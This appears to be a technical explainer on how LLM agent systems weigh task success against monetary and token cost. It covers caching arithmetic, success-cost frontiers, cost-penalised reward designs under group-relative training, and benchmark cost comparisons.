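# Success and cost in LLM agent systems: penalised objectives, trade-offs and the overuse of expensive calls

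## What an agent system spends and how spending is compared with success

An LLM agent system uses one or more large language models (LLMs) to work through a task in steps, calling tools or other models along the way. Companies use these systems to repair code, search archives and operate computers. Each step costs money and takes time, and spending more does not reliably improve the results. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents four times on each problem and found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. Developers therefore have to weigh success against cost. A system can learn to make unnecessary calls, or to call an expensive model where a cheap one would do, if cost is given too little weight, and it can learn to skip calls it needs if cost is given too much.

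### One task from start to finish

Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent system how much her electricity price rose between 2024 and 2025. The invoices are in a folder with several thousand other files. The system has a file-search tool, a calculator and two language models. One model, the planner, decides what happens next; some papers call it the orchestrator or the controller.

The planner starts with a tool call. It writes a search request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the search and returns 24 file names as text. The planner then passes the files to a worker, here a second, cheaper model, with instructions to total the bills and the consumption for each year. The worker opens the invoices with its own tool calls and returns $10,000 for 50,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024 and $9,000 for 40,000 in 2025. The planner sends these figures to the calculator, gets prices of 20 and 22.5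 cents per kilowatt-hour, and answers that the price rose by 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The record of every step, call and result in this attempt is a trajectory. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) counts tool calls, messages between agents and setting up a new agent, and gives the final stop action a cost of zero. In the bakery example, the sum must include everything the worker did, even though the planner received only four numbers.

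Larger systems have the same parts. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the planner chooses among workers, each with a profile of its abilities, cost and tools, and independent subtasks run in parallel. The planner need not be the strongest model in the system. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a planner with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to manage other models and tools. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents the company's most capable generally available model as a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

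### Kinds of cost

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long in English. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Prices vary far more between models. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents.

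Some calls carry an extra fee. Anthropic charges one cent for each web search and bills the search results as input, and its hosted agents cost a further 8 cents for each hour they run. Users also spend time waiting, and they can pay to wait less. Claude Fable 5.2 has a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

Researchers also count steps, tool calls or worker calls, which they can do without knowing prices. Ranking systems by these counts can give a different order from ranking them by cost. At OpenAI's prices, 10,000 tokens of input to Astra in one call cost 10 cents, while ten calls to Luna with the same amount of input each cost one cent in total.

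An agent design can also use fewer tokens than another but take longer, so which one is more efficient depends on whether someone is waiting for the answer. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) compared four designs on system administration tasks. The simplest, which loaded every configuration file into one prompt, used about 9,200 tokens per task and took 16 seconds. Another, which worked in a loop of reasoning and tool calls on a reduced context, used about 7,100 tokens but took 27 seconds.

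Money is the natural measure of spending for a buyer. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) warns against substitutes such as the number of parameters a model uses at a time. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B are about equal by that measure, yet one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. The paper also separates the variable cost of each run from the fixed cost of designing the agent, which matters less as the agent handles more tasks. Prices change, however. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported a 75% cut in what Anthropic charges for text its models have already processed. Such a cut can change how systems rank on cost even when their behaviour stays the same.

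### Why an early call costs more than its price

That discount matters because a language model keeps no memory between calls. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the instructions, the task and the history again at every step. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, describe the cost of a tool call as compounding: the result stays in the context, the text that the model reads, and the model processes it again at every later step. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, gives the size of the context as

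context at step t = starting text + everything the model and the tools added before step t.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a trajectory has ten steps, the starting text is 10,000 tokens long, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and input costs $10 per million tokens. The example leaves out output, which costs extra. The model reads 10,000 tokens at step 1, 12,000 at step 2 and 28,000 at step 10. Over the whole trajectory it reads 190,000 tokens, which costs $1.90, although the context never grows beyond 28,000 tokens.

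The model reads a 2,000-token result nine times if it arrives at the end of step 1, which costs 18 cents. If the same result arrives at the end of step 9, the model reads it once, which costs 2 cents.

Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They keep the processed text for a while and charge less for it when the next call begins with the same text. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text with GPT-6 models, and Anthropic charges between a tenth and a fortieth, depending on the model. If cached text is charged at a tenth of the normal price, the ten-step trajectory's 28,000 new tokens cost 28 cents and its 162,000 cached tokens cost 16 cents.

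| Invented example | Input tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 190,000 | $1.90 | $0.44 |
| Twenty steps | 580,000 | $5.80 | $1.01 |
| Result from step 1 of ten | 18,000 | $0.18 | $0.036 |
| Result from step 9 of ten | 2,000 | $0.02 | $0.02 |

Caching shrinks the penalty on early calls from nine times the late price to a little under twice. It does not remove the growth. Doubling the number of steps still multiplies the bill by 2.3, and a longer trajectory spends a larger share of its money on re-reading. (Anthropic also adds a quarter to the input price when it first stores the text, which the table ignores.)

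The full bill for one call has four parts, which Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write as

cost of a call = cached tokens read × their price + tokens written to the cache × their price + uncached input tokens × their price + output tokens × their price.

In their longest traces, re-reading the context accounted for up to 73% of the cost. A study that prices all input at the full rate can therefore overstate the cost, by about sevenfold for the coding agents that Kumar analysed.

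An expensive model can be the cheaper choice for a planner's next step. Suppose the history has reached 100,000 tokens and the step needs 500 tokens of output. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading the history from cache costs 2 cents and writing the output costs another 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 has list prices an eighth as high, but it has none of this history in its cache, so reading alone costs 10 cents. Kumar notes that handing the whole history to a weaker model for one step can save money only if the weaker model's full input price is below the stronger model's cached price. This condition does not apply when the planner hands over only a narrow piece of work. If the bakery's invoices run to 2,500 tokens each, for example, the worker keeps 60,000 tokens out of the planner's context, which avoids the cost of rereading them at later steps.

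Caching can also change which system is cheaper. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent that carried its full history through a long task cost $2.03 without caching, against $0.74 for one with a trimmed context. With caching, the full-history agent cost about $0.37 and the trimmed one $0.66, because the trimmed text had to be cached again each time it was rewritten. The full-history agent was less reliable, though the samples were small. When the harness rebuilt the prompt at each step, turning caching on produced no cached reads and slightly raised the cost. With suitable prompts the savings are dependable, and *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found them for all four models it tested, from three providers.

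### Success rates and the success-cost frontier

A system's success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. Its cost is usually an average per task. Both can vary between runs because the same system can take a different path each time, so *ParetoSaddler* (2026), a method for improving harnesses, defines quality and cost over a distribution of tasks and under a fixed list of prices.

| System | Cost per task | Success rate |
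|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% |
| B | $2 | 45% |
| C | $3 | 70% |
| D | $4 | 65% |

One system dominates another when it is at least as good on both success and cost and better on at least one. C dominates D because it costs less and succeeds more often. No system in the table dominates A, B or C, and these three form the success-cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. A system on the frontier is not necessarily worth its cost.

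Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks and tosses a coin for each, sending it to A on heads and C on tails. About 500 tasks go to A, for $500 and 200 successes, and the other 500 go to C, for $1,500 and 350 successes. Together that is $2,000 and 550 successes, or $2 per task and a 55% success rate. B also costs $2 per task, but its success rate is only 45%.

The coin can also be biased. If a task goes to C with probability p and otherwise to A, the average cost is 1 + 2p dollars and the average success rate is 40 + 30p percent. Both rise linearly with p, so varying p from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between A and C. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues draw their frontier along such lines, which removes a single call to GPT-4 from it. The practical importance of this is less clear. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) looked for frontier points that score highest when a fixed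 price per unit of cost is subtracted from quality. B never scores highest, whatever the price. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, only 6 of the 15 frontier points qualified, but keeping those six preserved more than 99.9% of the area under the frontier.

The mixture achieves its cost and success rate only on average. A customer with one task gets either A or C, and some customers will care which. The mixture is also a useful baseline for a model selector, a component that looks at each query and picks one model from a pool. A selector whose results fall on the line between A and C does no better than choosing between them at random.

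The comparison depends on what the cost axis measures. If D answers in ten seconds and C takes a minute, C no longer dominates D on a chart of success against waiting time. Published charts use different measures. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots accuracy against cost and gives tokens a separate chart, while *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, uses the number of steps. Each harness in *OfficePrism* counts steps differently, so comparisons across harnesses are only indicative. Small gaps also need care, and Kapoor and colleagues ran every agent five times before placing it on the chart.

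### Learning from a checkable answer

A frontier compares finished systems, while training changes what a system does. Planners are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an update makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. This is simplest when software can check the answer. For the bakery question, the checker compares the reply with 2.5 cents and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

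In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers in the required format. They put no constraint on its reasoning and no penalty on the length of its responses. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

They used group-relative training (GRPO, for Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method scores each attempt against the others:

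advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. If two of eight attempts at the bakery question are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the wrong ones. (The complete method also limits how far the model can move in one update.)

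When all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on a large collection of mathematics problems. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts have the same result, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias.

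In an agent system, the formula assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so every call in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including calls that contributed nothing. If the reward depends only on the answer, a correct attempt with three calls gets the same advantage as a correct attempt with twelve, so training does not favour the shorter one.

When the reward includes a penalty for cost, dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly magnify a small penalty. If seven of eight correct attempts earn 1.00 and the eighth earns 0.99 because it made an extra call, the seven get advantages of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the eighth attempt had failed, because the division removes the scale of the difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and gives the eighth attempt about −0.009. With either formula, the penalty has no effect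 on the advantages when all the attempts make the same number of equally penalised calls. Ye and colleagues point out that this becomes a problem when no attempt in the group makes any calls, because the penalty then gives the model no difference between attempts to learn from.

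## Theory: turning success and cost into one objective

Developers have to combine success and cost in one objective because a success-cost frontier does not determine which of its points to choose, and reinforcement learning needs a single number for each attempt. They can subtract cost from the score of every attempt, subtract it only from successful ones, or maximise success within a budget. Each option implies how much cost a correct answer is worth, and group-relative training can distort that value.

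### The additive penalty

The simplest objective charges for every action, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Nie, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution*, use it for agents that answer questions from a database:

score of a trajectory = usefulness of the answer − λ × total cost of its steps.

The cost penalty λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. At λ = 0, only the answer counts.

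Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAO-ARAG*, apply the same idea to a planner that assembles a workflow for each question. Its workers can split or rewrite the question, search, select documents and write the answer. The planner's reward is

reward = F1 − α × (token cost + turn cost + search cost) − format penalty.

F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. α corresponds to λ. The format penalty applies when the planner writes a workflow that the software cannot run. If a question takes several turns, every turn receives the F1 of the final answer but is penalised only for its own costs.

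Chen and colleagues express these costs as unitless scores instead of dollars. They scale the token cost so that the most expensive workflow, at about $0.0006 per question, counts as 1. Turn cost stands for waiting time and also runs from 0 to 1, and a search always counts as 1. They acknowledge that all three could be measured in money, but treat them as equally important. A search therefore counts as much for the planner as all the tokens of the most expensive workflow, whatever the search engine charges.

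This scaling makes α easy to interpret. At α = 0.2, adding a search increases the reward only if it raises F1 by more than 0.2. In their tests, searching before answering raised a model's average F1 from 0.36 to 0.44, so searching on every question would lower the average reward at this α. A planner could still pick out questions where the gain is larger. It is unsurprising that their planner fell back on overly simple workflows once α exceeded 0.2.

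### λ as an exchange rate

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R and cost is in dollars. Dividing the additive objective by λ changes its scale but not its ranking of systems:

R × success − λ × cost becomes (R/λ) × success − cost.

The ratio R/λ is the dollar value of a success. If R is 1, a success is worth $20 when λ is 0.05 per dollar and $2 when λ is 0.5. A developer who tunes λ by trial and error is also setting this value, perhaps without noticing.

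Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, start from the dollar value instead. They define the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and score each query as

reward = −(cost in dollars + price of latency × waiting time + price of error × error),

where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If waiting costs nothing, this ranks systems exactly as the additive penalty does, with a price of error equal to R/λ.

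They estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. A successful suit costs about $500,000, and by their figures roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives $333 per error. The estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the price to society is probably much higher.

Zellinger and Thomson use prices like this to argue for usually choosing the strongest model. They compared three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with three other models on 500 hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query but made far fewer mistakes. When waiting time was given no cost, they were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents (the figure in the results section; the abstract gives one cent). A worker who needs five minutes to redo a failed task costs more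 than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that when AI takes over meaningful human work, errors will usually cost far more than running the model.

This is convincing when the stronger model is clearly more accurate, but a high price of error does not justify an expensive call that hardly changes the chance of success.

### When a call is worth making

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive a break-even rule from the additive objective. A model can answer from memory or call a tool first. Its expected score is R × P(tool) − λ × C(tool) if it makes the call and R × P(memory) − λ × C(memory) if it doesn't, where P is the probability of a correct answer and C the cost. The call is worth making when

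P(tool) − P(memory) > (λ/R) × (C(tool) − C(memory)).

The left side is the gain in success probability, and the right side is the extra cost, converted into the same units at the exchange rate. The same rule applies to the choice between a cheap worker and an expensive one.

In an agent system, the extra cost of a call has to include rereading its result at every later step. The gain can also depend on several calls together. In the bakery example, a list of file names doesn't improve the answer until a worker opens the files. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) describes the same problem in systems that try one model after another. A system that considers only the next model may stop too early, because the model after that could do very well. The rule should therefore compare whole plans, including what the planner would do after the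 call.

Zeng and colleagues use the rule to explain tool overuse. One cause is a λ near zero, as when training rewards only success. The right side of the rule then vanishes, so even a gain of 0.0001 justifies a call at any cost. They call this overuse rational because the model is doing what its objective rewards.

The other cause is a wrong estimate of the gain. Suppose a model would be right 95% of the time from memory and 96% with a tool, and the penalty for a call is equivalent to 5 percentage points of success. The real gain of one point does not justify the call. But if the model estimates its chance of being right at 60% from memory and 100% with the tool, its estimated gain is 40 points and it makes the call.

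A developer can prevent this mistaken call by raising λ, but here the penalty would have to be eight times as high. At that level, the model would also skip a call that it correctly expects to add 30 points. With better estimates, the model would skip only the unnecessary call.

A low λ also cannot explain calls that make answers worse, because even at λ = 0 the rule requires a positive gain. Zeng and colleagues report that access to tools lowered average accuracy on easy mathematics questions, which suggests that the gain was estimated wrongly or that training did not reach the optimum. Part of the drop may be statistical, however, because they chose the easy questions by the models' scores without tools.

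### A cheap worker and an expensive one

Suppose a planner can choose between two workers. The cheap one succeeds on 70% of tasks at $0.02 per task, and the expensive one on 80% at $0.30. The expensive worker raises the success rate by 10 percentage points and costs 28 cents more per task, so it is worth using only if a success is worth more than 0.28/0.10 = $2.80. On easier tasks, where it might add only one point, the threshold would be $28. Zellinger and Thomson ran their comparison on the hardest level of their benchmark, which favours the strongest model.

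The planner can also use a cascade, which tries the cheap worker first, checks the answer and calls the expensive worker only if the answer is wrong. Suppose the check is free and perfect, and the expensive worker solves every task the cheap one does. In every hundred tasks, the cheap worker solves 70 and the expensive worker solves 10 of the remaining 30, so the success rate is 80%. The average cost is $0.02 + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.11 per task. The cascade dominates calling the expensive worker every time, whatever a success is worth, because it succeeds as often and costs less.

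If the checker misses a third of the wrong answers, the planner hands over only 20 of every 100 tasks, which lowers the cost to 8 cents and the success rate to about 76.7%.

| Option | Cost per task | Success rate | Net value if a success is worth $2 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap worker | $0.02 | 70% | $1.38 | $3.48 | $6.98 |
| Expensive worker | $0.30 | 80% | $1.30 | $3.70 | $7.70 |
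| Cheap-first, perfect check | $0.11 | 80% | $1.49 | $3.89 | $7.89 |
| Cheap-first, check misses a third | $0.08 | 76.7% | $1.45 | $3.75 | $7.59 |

With the weaker checker, the expensive worker becomes the better choice once a success is worth more than $6.60. The strongest-model argument therefore depends on the quality of the check. Zellinger and Thomson express this as

cascade's error rate = (1 − d) × small model's error rate + d × large model's error rate + covariance of handovers with the large model's errors − covariance of handovers with the small model's errors,

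where d is the share of tasks that the small model hands over. (A covariance is positive when two things happen together more often than chance would produce.) With the perfect checker, d is 0.3 and the first two terms give an error rate of 27%, which is what random handovers would achieve. The covariances are 14 and 21 percentage points, and they bring the rate down to 20%.

In Zellinger and Thomson's experiments, when waiting time was free, sending every question straight to the large model, Qwen3 235B, generally beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. An exception to their own advice was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than Qwen3 alone in most scenarios for mistakes costing up to $10,000. Llama was a poor solver on its own but unusually good at judging its own answers. Llama also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-checks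 look more accurate than they were, although Zellinger and Thomson expect that effect to be small.

A high price on waiting also weakens the case for the strongest model. When waiting was priced at $10 a minute, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades only if the price of error exceeded about $1,000. The study left out jobs such as processing large numbers of database records, where delay matters more.

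Dekoninck and colleagues tested how much the check matters. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, they gave a system ten models and measured its average quality over a range of budgets, with time as the cost. Choosing a model before seeing any answer scored 40.5, no better than interpolating between single models. Their cascade, which checked each answer against the benchmark's own tests, scored 53.2, but a new bug has no such tests. On benchmarks without a reliable check, their best method gained little more than a point over existing ones.

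### The gated reward

An additive penalty lowers the score of failures as well as successes. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, charge only for successes. Their planner can answer a question itself or call other models, and its reward is

reward = success × (K − λ × cost),

where success is 1 or 0 and K is a fixed bonus. A failure earns zero whatever it cost, so the planner cannot gain by failing cheaply. Among successful attempts, the cheaper one earns more.

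The gate also changes the break-even rule. *TAR* (2026), which trains agents that search for information about images, compares the probability of success with a search, p₁, and without one, p₀. With a reward of 1 for success and a cost of 1 for a search, searching pays when

p₁ − p₀ > λ × p₁.

Under an additive penalty, the right side would be λ. The gate multiplies it by p₁ because the search's cost counts only on success. In the two-worker example, with λ = 1 per dollar, the expensive worker is the better choice under the gate when 0.8 × (K − 0.30) exceeds 0.7 × (K − 0.02). This requires K to be above $2.26, compared with $2.80 under the additive penalty.

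The discount is largest on hard tasks. If an expensive worker succeeds on one task in ten, the nine failed calls do not reduce the planner's reward, although the company pays for all ten. A gated reward therefore gives a planner little reason to stop early on a hopeless task.

Raising λ should make a planner spend less. Under an additive objective, the best policy never becomes more expensive as λ rises, because a policy that outscores a cheaper one at a higher λ also outscores it at a lower λ. The gated form guarantees this only for money spent on successful attempts. Qian and colleagues found that a higher λ did not always lower costs, and tentatively attributed this to overly rigid cost constraints at extreme settings.

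### Hard budgets and the frontier points that a penalty misses

A company may know what it can spend without knowing what a success is worth. It can then maximise the success rate while keeping the average cost at or below a budget B. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a penalty:

maximise success − λ × (cost − B), and adjust λ until the budget holds.

λ rises while the average cost is above B and falls while it is below. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, train models this way, with limits on how often unwanted behaviour may occur. When the budget is binding and λ has settled, it is a shadow price, the extra success that one more dollar of budget would buy. *OmniRouter* (2025) reverses the problem by minimising cost subject to a minimum quality. Its multiplier rises when quality falls short, which pushes the system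 towards better models.

Dekoninck and colleagues prove how λ and the budget correspond for a model selector. For any average budget, there is a λ at which the best selector gives each query to the model with the highest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost.

If several models tie, the selector may have to choose at random between the cheapest and the most expensive of them to meet a target spend. Systems A (40% for $1) and C (70% for $3) from the frontier example both score 0.25 at λ = 0.15 per dollar, and a fair coin toss between them spends $2 per task on average. The selector always takes A at a slightly higher λ and C at a slightly lower one, so without the coin toss no λ would make it average $2.

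System B (45% success for $2) is not the best choice under any penalty, because it beats A only if a success is worth more than $20 and beats C only if a success is worth less than $4. Maximising a weighted sum of success and cost can select only points on the outer edge of the frontier, and B is not on that edge because it lies below the straight line from A to C.

Zellinger and Thomson do not consider this a major problem, since choosing at random between systems can reach any point on the line between them. They are right if the budget limits the average cost per task. But if the company can never spend more than $2 on a single task, it cannot use C, and B has the highest success rate of the systems it can afford. The developer then has to exclude C before setting a penalty.

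### How group-relative training changes the penalty

These rules describe the best policy for a given objective. Group-relative training does not optimise that objective directly, and its division by the group's standard deviation can change the effect of λ.

Suppose four successful attempts make 1, 2, 2 and 3 calls, and each earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of λ per call.

| Calls | Reward at λ = 0.05 | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Advantage in both cases |
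|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.50 | −1.41 |

A tenfold increase in the penalty has no effect. Each reward differs from the mean by λ times a difference in calls, and the standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of the calls, so λ cancels:

advantage = −(calls − mean calls) / standard deviation of calls.

*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), a study of models that call image tools, proves this for any group of correct attempts that differ in the number of charged calls. *ViRA* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which all N attempts succeed and only one has an extra cost. That attempt's advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the extra cost. For eight attempts this is −2.65, as in the earlier example. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, so the cancellation fails for very small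 penalties. *TAR* nevertheless uses the cancellation to explain why even small penalties lowered accuracy in its experiments.

λ matters more when some attempts fail. Suppose two attempts succeed and two fail, and in each pair one made a single call and the other three. At λ = 0.05 the successful attempts get advantages of +1.09 and +0.90, a difference of about 0.2. When every attempt succeeded, the same two extra calls made a difference of 2.83, about fourteen times as much. The effective price of a call therefore depends on how many attempts happen to succeed. *Act Wisely* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma: differences in accuracy drown out a mild penalty, while a strong one suppresses calls that hard tasks need.

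Once the reward includes a cost penalty, cost alone determines the updates from groups in which every attempt succeeds, and these groups become more common as the planner improves. Training can partly correct itself, because dropping a necessary call causes failures, and the difference between success and failure then becomes the main influence on the advantages again. This correction is weaker for calls that matter only occasionally. If a final check prevents a failure in one attempt out of fifty, eight attempts without it will still all succeed at least 85% of the time. In groups with no failures, an attempt that makes the check gets a lower advantage than an otherwise equal attempt that skips it.

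If all the attempts fail, the additive penalty does more harm. Four failures with 1, 2, 2 and 3 calls get the same advantages as in the table, so training reinforces the failure with the fewest calls. These may be tasks on which the planner should have made more calls. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves a similar result for answer length. When two answers are wrong, a length penalty gives the shorter one a positive advantage, but if the penalty applies only to correct answers, both advantages are zero.

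The process can reinforce itself, since fewer calls cause more failures and therefore more groups in which making fewer calls is rewarded. This is one route to call-count collapse, in which an agent almost stops making calls. A gated reward avoids this because every failure earns zero, so a group containing only failures has no effect on the planner.

An excessive λ can also make a success score below a failure. Under the additive penalty this happens when

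λ × (cost of the success − cost of the failure) > R.

Suppose three attempts make no calls and fail, while a fourth makes three calls and succeeds. At λ = 0.33, the successful attempt has a reward of 0.01 and an advantage of +1.73. At λ = 0.34, its reward is −0.02 and its advantage is −1.73. This small increase in λ moves the advantage from its highest possible value to its lowest, and raising λ further does not change the advantages in this group. *TAP* (2026) proves a related result for penalties on rule violations, which stop changing the advantages once they dominate the spread of rewards in the group.

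The gate does not fully prevent this reversal. In xRouter's formula, a success whose cost exceeds K/λ scores below zero, and so below every failure. A developer can prevent this by capping the cost and keeping λ times the cap below K.

Several methods try to make the size of λ matter again. *When Should a VLM Look?* normalises the reward for success as usual, but subtracts the mean from the cost without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with 1, 2, 2 and 3 calls, the advantages are +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05 with a penalty of 0.05 per call, and ten times as large with a penalty of 0.5. The method also ignores cost when every attempt fails. The penalty must still be chosen sensibly, because a large enough one can outweigh success.

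*GDPO* (2026) and Girgis and colleagues normalise each part of the reward separately before adding them. Girgis and colleagues show that, when the parts are combined first, the effective weight of a cost is

λ × standard deviation of the cost / standard deviation of the combined reward.

They tested both orders in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal, with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running its battery low. Combining first drove both rates close to zero even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let the agent use the 1% it was allowed. However, λ is still not a price in dollars. It is a weight per standard deviation of cost, so a group whose costs differ by a cent can be penalised as strongly as one whose costs differ by a dollar.

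*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) keeps the combined reward and adjusts the size of the penalty. It aims to give a correct answer of average length an advantage of at least zero. This cannot always work when nearly every attempt is correct, because advantages within a group sum to zero and some correct answers must fall below the mean reward.

Another solution is to drop the groups in which λ cancels. *APR* (2026) points out that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this by updating only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect attempts. But this also removes the pressure to save calls on tasks that the planner always solves, where there may be the most to save.

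## Benchmark comparisons: what agents achieve for their cost

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

The objectives in the previous section require measured success rates and costs, but papers on agents rarely reported costs in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three well-known agent designs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LDB debugs failing code step by step, Reflexion writes a critique of a failed attempt before trying again, and LATS explores a tree of alternative solutions.

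They compared these designs with much simpler strategies. One, called warming, calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping once the code passes the example tests supplied with the problem, and adds some randomness in later attempts. Another, called escalation, is a cascade that moves to a more expensive model whenever a test fails.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
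| One call to GPT-4 | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best elaborate design at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. The papers on the three designs had not compared them with plain retries, so it was unclear whether their gains came from debugging and reflection or simply from extra attempts.

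HumanEval suits retries unusually well because checking an answer against the example tests costs almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that elaborate designs might help on harder tasks, and later results support this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 project from the same group, compared specialised harnesses with a general-purpose one. On repairs to real software, the specialised harness was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. Across three benchmarks, the general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

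The way a benchmark poses its questions can also distort costs. NovelQA loads a novel once and asks all the questions about it together. Under these conditions, retrieving only the relevant passages cost half as much as giving the model the whole book. When Kapoor and colleagues asked the questions one at a time, as a reader would, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy. (Prompt caching would narrow that gap today.)

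They advised evaluators to publish token counts beside dollar costs so that readers could recalculate costs when prices changed. Evaluators were slow to report costs at all. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reviewed six other leaderboards and evaluation frameworks in 2025 and found a full cost comparison in only one. Cost reporting has since become more detailed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, publishes a cost per task and has accounted for cached tokens since June.

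### Nine models on nine benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. A shared harness recorded the tokens and cost of every model call.

The most expensive run was on the success-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, a cheaper run was at least as accurate. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven benchmarks. Its input price was 1/150 that of Claude Opus 4.1, and a model that cheap can be on the frontier even if its score is too low to be useful.

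Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran, but on the dollar frontier in only one, because its tokens were expensive. Token use is a better guide to how the agents behaved than dollar cost, which changes when providers change their prices. For example, the price of OpenAI's o3, one of the tested models, had fallen by 80% since its release.

Most of these results come from single runs, and some of the published costs were wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the costs from the leaderboard's token logs. The recalculated cost matched the published one for the median run, but in the worst case the published cost was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the logs counted cached tokens twice. The costs of another 16 runs were based on old o3 prices, which were five times the current ones.

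Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether each step up the frontier, from one run to the next more expensive one, brought a real gain in accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, chance could explain 27 of the 35 steps. On a set of 48 software repairs, the most accurate run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than a run costing $34.16, but that gap was too small to establish that the more expensive system was better. The exception was USACO, a benchmark with 307 programming problems, where chance could not explain any of the four steps.

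### What five more successes cost

In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 75 tasks with real patient data, such as correcting X-ray reports, finding tumours on microscope slides and auditing hospital records. Each agent attempted each task once. The OpenAI models ran in the Codex harness and the Anthropic models in Claude Code.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 75 | Total cost | Cost per success |
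|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | $120 | $3.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | $136 | $3.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | $189 | $7.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | $284 | $7.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | $354 | $8.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | $505 | $21.05 |

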